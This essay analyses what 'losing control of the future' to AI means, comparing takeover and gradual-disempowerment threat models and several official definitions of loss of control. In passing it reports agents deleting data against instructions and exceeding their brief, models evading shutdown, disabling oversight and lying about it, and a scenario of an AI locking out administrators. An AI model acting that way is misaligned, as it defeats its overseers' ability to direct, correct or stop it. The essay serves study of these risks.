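# Must Humans Stay in Charge? What "Losing Control of the Future" Means

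## What is meant by humanity losing control of its future

Many researchers, AI companies and governments warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause humanity to lose control of its future. Broadly, they worry that AI systems, rather than people, will at some point shape what happens to people and their descendants. The phrase "losing control" is used for very different events. Some people mean that a machine deceives its makers and seizes power. Others mean a slow change in which companies, ministries and households leave more and more choices to software, without anyone intending harm. The outcomes they have in mind range from human extinction to a rich and peaceful world in which people have no say.

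In late 2026, AI systems work as agents, carrying out long chains of actions with little supervision, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Because such systems are already on sale, companies and governments now face the question of how much to leave to them.

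### Threat models

To examine a warning of this kind, we need an account of how the harm would come about, which researchers call a threat model. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. He compares it to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve work, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. *Threat models*, on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, gives a shorter definition from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He defines a threat model as a story of how people come to build artificial general intelligence, combined with a story of how that leads to catastrophe. In practice, a threat model should specify who or what causes the harm, by what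 steps, to whom, and under what conditions.

The word "threat" suggests an attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer for whom threat modelling means working out how "threat actors" could use advanced AI to bring about a catastrophe. That suits terrorism or cybercrime. It suits loss of control badly, since there may be no attacker at all, and for that reason Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers to speak of "risk pathways". Each pathway runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. Chin draws one for a sudden loss of control and another for a gradual one:

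| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system with superintelligent capabilities | AI systems with general capabilities |
| Event | The system creates bioweapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | Humans lose autonomy |
| Source of the harm | A single AI agent | Many agents interacting |
| Historical analogy | The 1973 military coup in Chile | The 2010 "Flash Crash" on US stock markets |

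The pathways in both columns have weaker support than they appear to. Chin takes the sudden pathway from a work of fiction, and observes that people who argue for this scenario seldom spell out the physical steps, because they regard catastrophe as the default once a superintelligence exists. The Flash Crash is a loose analogy for the gradual pathway. Trading algorithms that firms had adopted over many years helped wipe out almost $1 trillion of market value, which makes it a good example of slow entrenchment ending in sudden failure. But prices rebounded within half an hour and, as Chin grants, nobody lost their life or autonomy, so it is a poor example of a lasting loss.

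### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and existential catastrophe

A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against their makers' or users' intentions. Bales notes that the traditional case for expecting a takeover requires AI that is both extremely power-seeking and extremely capable, and sceptics doubt one or the other.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. It argues that institutions have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without people's work. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios,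 points out that they all assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI will keep improving without interruption.

Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord also counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: the death of every human being, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself count as disempowerment in the paper, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the means to replace it and institutions able to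 revise the arrangement. Any claim that the loss would be permanent also needs a separate argument.

The separation also affects how one adds up the risk. Let E be the event that humanity reaches any of the three endpoints, and C a civilisation-scale disaster in which AI plays a part. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the chance that humanity then reaches at least one of the three endpoints. For illustration, if the disaster had a 10% chance of happening and humanity had an 80% chance of avoiding all three endpoints afterward, the first term would be 2%. A slow and peaceful disempowerment belongs to the second term, which these figures don't cover, so a forecaster who considers only disasters in effect sets that term to zero.

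### Control of a system and control of the future

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control of a particular AI system, so that its operators can no longer direct, correct or stop it, or they can lose control of the future, so that they can no longer bring about the world they want. Chin and colleagues complain that writers blur these two losses and often imply that the first leads to the second without explaining how. Most of the definitions they survey, including those of several AI companies, concern control of systems.

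People can lose control of an AI system without humanity losing control of its future, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an AI agent at a bank ignores its instructions and copies files it should have left alone, and the staff notice within the hour and shut it down. The bank lost control of a system, but this did not change humanity's future.

Bales calls the opposite case "systemic control loss". In this scenario, AI becomes better, cheaper or faster than people at one task after another. Groups that hand work over to it outcompete those that hold back, until the most powerful companies and states have given AI most of their central decisions. Each system may do just what its owner asked, such as enriching a firm or raising a country's GDP. But these targets are narrow or imperfect, and when many systems compete to pursue them, the outcome is one that nobody chose. No group can easily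 step back, because its rivals would overtake it, and the people who profit have little wish to. Bales considers this possibility worth investigating but does not claim that it is likely. If the mechanism is sound, people could lose control of the future even if engineers learned to control individual AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues separately conclude that methods for making single systems follow their designers' intentions will not be enough.

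Humans could also lose control without AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues point out that disruption is enough. If failures in automated logistics made the food supply unreliable, people would have lost control of something they care about a great deal, even though no machine would have taken charge.

### Where the phrase comes from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a people has destroyed its machines for fear of becoming subject to them. Turing described control as something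 machines would gain, but he did not specify what they would control or distinguish between machines seizing power and being given it.

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, the AI researcher Christiano (2014) gave as the third impact that "human values won't be the only thing shaping the future". He argued that human wishes have so far been almost the only force pushing society in a chosen direction, and that automated decision-making could add others. For example, a company such as PepsiCo is now subject to human interests, but under autonomous management it might pursue aims that no human shares. He also wrote that it becomes harder for humans "to directly control what happens" once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment, because a few billion people cannot closely manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers.

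The word "directly" limits that second claim. Christiano allowed that machines might make decisions that serve human interests, share human values, or have other worthwhile values. Human management could therefore decline without the future turning out badly. Christiano called this third impact the most speculative of the three and probably negative, and thought coordination was more likely to prevent it than the other two.

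The phrase reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which had more than 27,000 signatures by early May of that year. The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Shortly before this question, they described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories to build digital minds that not even their creators can "reliably control". Within a few lines, the letter applies the word "control" to a machine, an industry and a whole civilisation. It does not explain how losing control of a machine would lead to losing control of civilisation.

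### The argument in five steps

An attempt to supply the missing connection came in 2024 from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. Where competence matters, people will therefore probably allocate most decisions to AI systems.
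3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their superior decision-making will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, the future will be bad according to human values.

AI Impacts allows that AI systems might satisfy the first step by being cheaper or faster than people, even without better judgement. The wiki page illustrates the position people would then be in with a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many apply, and the child has no good way to tell the honest candidates from those who merely interview well.

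The second and third steps belong to different threat models. In the second, people hand decisions over to AI systems because they benefit from doing so. In the third, AI systems take more control for themselves, which is close to a takeover. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) omits the third step, so its version of the argument does not require any AI system to misbehave. It also softens the conclusion, stating that a future outside human control will "probably" be bad for humans. An earlier draft, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, has "a high chance" instead. The wording affects how the claim can be tested, because one convincing example of a good future that humans do not control would refute the unqualified version but not the other two.

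The argument depends mainly on its last two steps. Someone could accept the first three and be pleased, as a patient is pleased to have a better surgeon. The fourth step moves from a claim about who makes decisions to a claim about control, and the fifth concludes that losing control would be bad. These are also the steps that writers most often leave unargued. AI Impacts states both as conditionals, without supporting argument. The only counterargument on its page concerns the fourth step, and is that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software far superior to them. Grace and Young add that people already deal with companies more competent than any individual, by keeping track of which ones they can trust and making them compete for customers, and could treat AI systems the same way. Neither reply directly addresses the fifth step. AI Impacts lists Christiano among the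 argument's probable supporters, but the sentence it quotes from him is the one about direct control, which does not go as far as either conclusion. Defending the fourth step requires showing that people who no longer make the decisions also cannot redirect them or take them back, and defending the fifth requires a reason to think that whoever or whatever shapes the future in their place would do it badly.

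## What current definitions of loss of control include and leave out

Governments, research groups and emergency planners now use "loss of control" in laws, reports and response plans, where someone has to decide whether a given event counts. All six definitions below cover a misaligned AI that permanently takes over. They differ on milder events, and only one clearly covers a slow, lawful transfer of decisions to AI, which could matter just as much for who shapes the future.

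### Official and expert definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead said "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether a scenario counts if regaining control is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes such scenarios. A footnote limits the discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control, and excludes passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control wears away. The report discusses scenarios similar to passive loss partly under a separate heading, risks to human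 autonomy.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists loss of control as one of four specified "systemic risks", along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

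In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND define loss of control as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Two more definitions appear in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One comes from the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control, including acting against instructions, going beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The last of the seven is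 a catch-all for behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The other definition comes from a consensus statement that AI experts signed in Shanghai in 2025, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories describe general-purpose AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", but it also expressly includes scenarios of "passively ceding control".

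According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. A developer may therefore have to judge whether an incident amounts to loss of control to know whether to report it.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases bring out the differences:

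- (a) An AI agent deletes a firm's data against instructions, and staff stop it within the hour.
- (b) A misaligned AI seizes power for good.
- (c) AI systems lawfully come to make nearly all important decisions, and people live well.
- (d) A dictator rules through AI systems that obey every order.

| Definition | (a) Deleted data | (b) Permanent takeover | (c) Lawful AI rule | (d) Dictator with obedient AI |
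|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes | Unclear, and outside its main discussion | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes by the wording, no in practice | Yes | Only if people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shanghai statement | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
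| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | Yes | Yes, if there is no clear way back | No |

Case (a) has already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after an explicit instruction to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked for the cheapest option. Both are losses of control under the bill if its closing phrase about harm to humanity applies only to the last of the seven behaviours, which is the more natural reading. The EU Code's wording also fits, since nobody could "reliably direct" these systems. But the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Stix and colleagues conclude that the drafters did not mean to include such small events. Under RAND's definition,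 the answer depends largely on the word "potentially". An agent that deletes a retailer's files is a nuisance, but the same fault at the operator of a power grid might qualify.

The definitions diverge most on case (c). If people could take the decisions back by an ordinary vote, they have delegated them, and it would be odd to describe the AI systems as outside anyone's control. If taking the decisions back would wreck the economy, the words "extremely costly" start to fit, even though no AI system has resisted anyone. The EU Code is also hard to apply here because it concerns the ability to shut down "a model". Engineers might be able to switch off any single model even though society could not cope with losing all of them at once. Under the bill, there is no loss of control, because each system behaves as its operators intended.

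Under the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the EU Code, how well people live in case (c) doesn't affect whether it counts as a loss of control. But the Shanghai statement's definition includes catastrophic and existential risk, and RAND's includes potentially catastrophic consequences. This affects the last step of AI Impacts' argument, that a future outside human control will be bad. Under the Shanghai definition, every loss of control is dangerous by definition, so nobody could use a harmless example to test whether losing control is dangerous.

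None of the definitions covers case (d), because somebody still controls the AI. The EU Code mentions risks from concentration of power, but separately from loss of control. The separation makes sense because preventing a dictatorship takes different measures from preventing an AI system from disobeying. Still, in case (d) nearly everyone would have lost as much influence over the future as in case (b). If a government watched only for loss of control as these documents define it, it could miss case (d).

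### What the definitions disagree about

The definitions differ in how capable an AI system must be for loss of control to occur. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers use the term only for AI that is more intelligent than humans, and others only for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires just a "sufficiently capable machine". The bill applies to any AI system. A definition that requires high capability means that loss of control can only happen in the future. It also excludes the possibility that people lose influence to many systems that are not very capable individually.

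Definitions also differ in whether people have to lose control or oversight. Someone who watches an agent delete files but cannot stop it has oversight without control. A thermostat that keeps a room at the chosen temperature while nobody looks at it gives people control without oversight. Definitions based on oversight can also make a formality look like protection. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) repeats a warning by the legal scholar Riikka Koulu that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an automated system does, risks becoming an "empty procedural shell". As for definitions based on control, Chin and colleagues point out that existing work often does not explain what control is, which leaves unclear what people would lose.

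Definitions also differ on whether loss of control must be hard to reverse. The EU Code's wording covers a failure that lasts a minute, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be no clear way to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plan on the distinction between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible", because responders can still act in the first case. It adds that even an irrecoverable loss need not end in extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might survive indefinitely with little say in how the world is run.

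Severity and recoverability are separate, though writers often merge them. A power failure caused by AI could kill thousands but be over in a week, while a lawful handover of control to AI could be permanent without doing any visible damage. Some institutions grade loss of control on a scale. Level 5, the highest in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), combines compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale, so an irreversible but harmless event would meet only part of that description.

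### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to find out what "loss of control" means from how people use it. Other industries were little help because they use the term for such different events: an aircraft leaving its flight path, a nuclear chain reaction that ends in an explosion, or a radioactive source that has gone missing. So the researchers examined 130 works on AI from universities, think tanks and government agencies to see which events the writers had in mind.

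They narrowed these down in three stages. They first kept passages that either narrated how an outcome came about or argued in detail how AI could cause it. They then kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, and those in the 2025 editions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios. Finally, they kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate, half from published figures and half from their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

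The team rated each scenario on two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones up again. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, on the reasoning that events cost more when they hurt more people and when they last longer. Because the estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, they converted them to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

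score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

They took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it costs at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation). This comes to 62 on the scale, and the top figure is nearly 400,000 times larger. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. They found no agreed figure for it, so they placed it by judgement.

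| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible damage, permanent, such as human extinction | 4 |

In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists and recovery is slow. Since no concrete scenario fell below the lower boundary, Stix and colleagues propose to call events below it deviations and not count them as loss of control, which would exclude case (a).

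The taxonomy helps separate a deleted database from a disaster, and it shows how few writers describe a loss of control in enough detail to estimate its cost. The evidence for its boundaries is weaker. Works about the dangers of future AI are unlikely to mention minor mishaps, so the absence of such mishaps tells us little about how people use "loss of control" elsewhere. The method also favours outcomes whose cost is easy to estimate. The team acknowledges that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 because its cost is simple to calculate.

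The team used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both dimensions. They defend this as roughly right for the scenarios they plotted, but it means the chart cannot show a disaster that is terrible and brief, or a loss that is mild and permanent. Case (c) would be the clearest example of a mild, permanent loss, because if AI rule made people richer, its economic cost would be zero or less even if it could never be reversed.

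Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope "due to its uncertain nature", and they count only negative outcomes as loss-of-control scenarios. These limits are reasonable for a guide to emergency preparedness, but they mean we can't use the taxonomy to judge how likely or severe gradual disempowerment is. Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to tell when people lost control.

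### The safety engineer's approach

Engineers who work on aircraft and power plants use STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method that starts from a particular system and does not need a universal definition of loss of control. In STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within specified limits. A controller acts to keep it there, and has lost control if the system leaves those limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching technique for finding hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to AI.

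The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands (the controller), what carries them out (the actuator), what the commands are meant to govern (the controlled process) and what sends information back (the sensor). Then they work out when each control action would be unsafe and search for the causes.

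*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the method to companies developing advanced AI, uses four questions to find these causes. Suppose that in case (a) the staff had failed to stop the agent. The questions would separate four explanations:

1. The staff had accurate information and still made the wrong choice, perhaps because they took the deletions for routine maintenance.
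2. They made the wrong choice because the activity logs were late or false.
3. They gave the order to stop, but it never reached the agent.
4. The order reached the agent, which carried on deleting.

Each explanation calls for a different repair, such as better training, better logs, a more reliable off switch or a different model. A definition that only covers whether the firm "lost control" would not help it choose between them. The method can also uncover hazards when nothing has malfunctioned. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system may become dangerous even if every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to, which is the kind of failure Bales worries about.

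But the analysts have to choose the losses themselves, because STPA doesn't determine them, and their choice brings back much of the disagreement over definitions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists losses from the viewpoint of AI developers and their executives: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's own infrastructure and code. The list doesn't include humanity's future. Barrett and colleagues allow for much larger losses, including extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control. If authoritarian control counts as a loss, case (d) is a failure even though the AI obeyed every order. Case (c) is a failure only if the analysts decide that people's ability to take decisions back is worth protecting for its own sake. Barrett and colleagues cite one writer who partly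 supports this view by treating loss of control over an AI as a psychological harm, whatever else follows.

The method is also hard to apply to humanity as a whole. Barrett and colleagues used a simple control structure and did not fully address systems with many AI agents, self-modifying AI, or no single controller. They leave open whether the framework would work for artificial general intelligence. For example, a national economy in which thousands of firms have handed their decisions to competing AI systems has no single controller, so an analyst would first have to specify who was supposed to control it.

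### Whether policy needs a strict definition

Governments have cooperated on loss of control without an agreed definition of where it begins. The House of Lords Library notes that the United Kingdom adopted non-statutory principles on loss of control by signing international declarations on AI safety. One of these was the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, whose signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and called for urgent work to understand such risks.

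A loose term may work better than a strict one when the technology changes quickly, because a list of forbidden behaviours would miss a failure that nobody had thought of. The EU Code therefore tells companies to read the text in light of its purpose, and to settle doubts about the list of risks by considering how likely and how severe the harm is. Courts manage to apply words such as "reasonable" in much the same way, without a formula.

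Emergency planners need a more precise definition, because an official may have to use it to decide whether to disconnect a data centre. Vagueness does little harm in a declaration, which nobody has to apply to a particular event. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detection. Stix and colleagues fear that without a shared definition, people will raise the alarm over trivial events, overlook real early warnings, and eventually dismiss the whole threat as speculation.

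Not everyone needs the same definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* deliberately uses a narrow one because catastrophic incidents call for different treatment, while a company's own incident log should include case (a). But readers may wrongly apply a conclusion reached under one definition to another. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a co-author of the institute's report, describes loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening", and mentions models that deceive evaluators or change code to avoid shutdown in research settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on similar laboratory evidence, including models that disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but it concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of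 control. AI agents have become considerably more capable since then, but much of the disagreement exists because Tkeshelashvili and the report use "loss of control" for different events.

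## What it takes to be in control, and who can lose it

A thermostat shows what engineers mean by control. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. The room then warms or cools, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this loop feedback. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics on it, treating control as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. In 1956 the psychiatrist Ross Ashby added that the system needs enough capacity to counteract "disturbances", meaning whatever pushes it off course. Most heating systems can make up for the heat lost through an open window, but they may not be able to keep a room warm in a blizzard.

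Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, where the goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C, but it doesn't meet this definition because someone else has to choose the temperature. A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states, such as any temperature between 18°C and 22°C. Travelling faster than light fails the definition because it is impossible, and winning the lottery fails because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because the sun would rise whatever people did.

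Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller may just want to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. This flexibility lets the definition cover both machines and governments, but it also means that two people could agree on every fact about a government and still disagree about whether it is in control, because one of them expects more of it.

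The definition also distinguishes the "entity", which sets a goal, from the "system", which is the means of reaching it. An entity can be a person, a company, a research community, or an AI system whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. The entity and the system can overlap. The United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and it was also part of the Apollo programme that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers.

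### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things an entity needs to be in control. One of their examples, a company that wants to deliver parcels on time and at a reasonable cost, illustrates all four.

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** Suppose snow closes a road, so that a truck can no longer reach its destination by noon. The managers can send the goods another way, deliver them late, or cancel the delivery if the alternatives cost too much. By giving up a small goal, they protect a larger one, which is to make a profit. If they insisted on the original route, they might lose both.

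2. **A working control loop.** The company has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over again. Managers learn where the trucks are, choose which to reroute, and tell the drivers. To choose well, they need a reasonably accurate model of how their actions will affect the traffic, the drivers and the customers. They do not steer the trucks themselves. Much of their intervention is indirect, through rules and incentives such as a bonus for meeting a delivery target.

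3. **Enough variety of response.** Ashby's "law of requisite variety" states that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. If one truck breaks down, the company can send a replacement. If an earthquake stops most of the fleet, no decision by the managers will get the parcels out on time. Speed matters too, since managers who check on the trucks once a week cannot respond to a traffic jam. Nor does it help to own spare trucks if company policy forbids anyone to use them. Chin and colleagues call what a system could do its intrinsic variety and what it would actually do its effective variety, and control depends on the latter.

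4. **Aligned sub-goals.** Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work is neither, so the company can ignore it. A driver who steals the truck and everything in it has a misaligned goal. The driver is in control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. Incentives can also cause misalignment. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode that drivers scan at the right address, a driver can scan the parcel and keep it.

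Variety and alignment often conflict. Drivers who can choose their own routes cope better with surprises, but they have more opportunity to pursue their own ends. Strict rules make both harder. Partly for this reason, Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody can have absolute control.

They also express the idea as a function of a goal g and a system s:

f(g, s) = yes, if g is plausible and s can reliably achieve it; otherwise no.

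An entity controls a goal g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The company may therefore control deliveries within a city but not to mountain villages. An entity is in control in general if it sets only goals, and uses only systems, for which the answer is yes.

An awkward consequence of the general version is that people can gain control by wanting less. A prisoner who only ever sets goals achievable inside a cell would satisfy it. Chin and colleagues recognise that greater variety, such as more money, widens the range of goals people can plausibly pursue, but a yes-or-no function does not measure how wide that range is. This matters for the future of humanity because people with little influence might stop wanting things they could no longer get, and by this test they would be fully in control.

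### Luck, guardians and implanted wants

Whether someone is in control depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the delivery company's software fails one morning and each driver happens to pick up the right parcels. Every parcel arrives on time, but nobody was in control, because the same arrangement would almost certainly fail the next day. Chin and colleagues get this case right by ruling out reliability that comes from chance alone. A well-run company that loses one parcel in a year, however, is still in control. A run of good results is therefore weak evidence of control unless something could have gone wrong and people would have corrected it.

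A harder case is a guardian, perhaps an AI system, that supplies whatever people want. If people have to ask, they are in control, because they use the guardian to reach their goals, much as the company uses its drivers. But suppose the guardian anticipates every wish. People's goals then come about without any action on their part, and Chin and colleagues treat such goals as foregone conclusions. Read literally, their definition implies that these people have no more control over their lives than over the sunrise. It seems odd that control should depend on whether they make a request.

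A better test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed in *Elbow Room* (1984) that A controls B if A can get B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. For the guardian, we can ask what it would do if people wanted something it would rather not provide, such as less effective medicine in return for more privacy, or its own retirement. If it would comply, people control it, but if it would refuse, they get what they want only while their wants stay within limits the guardian sets. Philosophers who understand freedom as non-domination would object to those limits even if the guardian never had to enforce them.

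Dennett's account concerns control over a particular thing, while Chin and colleagues ask whether people can reach their goals. People can have one without the other. For example, a perfectly obedient but incompetent guardian would be under people's control and still leave them unable to get what they want.

Someone who has been brainwashed may reliably achieve the goals implanted in them, which raises the question of whether they are in control. Chin and colleagues offer a partial answer. They describe people radicalised by online content who still want a fair and peaceful society but now pursue it in ways that undermine it. These people have lost control even if they achieve their new goals, because those goals work against their higher ones. But if the manipulation had also changed their highest values, their goals would no longer conflict, and the definition would count them as in control.

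Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which deals with this case more directly. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. The second condition excludes decisions produced by brainwashing, indoctrination or subliminal persuasion. To make the process their own, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it, and they must base these beliefs appropriately on evidence.

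The line between influence and manipulation is still hard to draw, since everyone gets some of their wants from parents, schools and advertisements. Chin and colleagues accept that people may not have consciously chosen the values behind their goals. But a definition of control needs some condition of this kind. Without it, a guardian could put everyone "in control" by making them want whatever it already provides.

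### Human control over machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to clarify the phrase "meaningful human control", which came from the debate about autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners, scholars and many governments had agreed that they should remain under meaningful human control, but engineers had no detailed account of what this required. It takes more than a person's presence, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but may have neither the information nor the options to influence it.

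They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds both to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon with the same fault might perform well in every test and then attack the wrong people.

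The second condition, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. That person need not make a decision at the moment of the outcome. A drunk driver may be too impaired to be responsible at the time of a crash, but responsibility for the crash goes back to the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, responsibility for an accident with an automated system may lie with a designer who made it impossible for the operator to check whether the system was working properly.

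Suppose the delivery company has an AI system plan its routes. If the managers care about the drivers' safety, tracking requires the system to keep trucks off an icy road, even if this delays the parcels. Tracing requires that if a truck crashes, a manager or engineer can answer for it. The company could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving each route.

The two conditions are narrower than Chin and colleagues' definition, because they concern responsibility for what a system does and do not require people to achieve their wider goals. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track, which could be those of its designers or of legislators, even if the operator disagrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. People who disagree about whose reasons are relevant may therefore disagree about whether a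 system is under control.

Control also comes in degrees. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, describes five aspects of it:

- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
- how well one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
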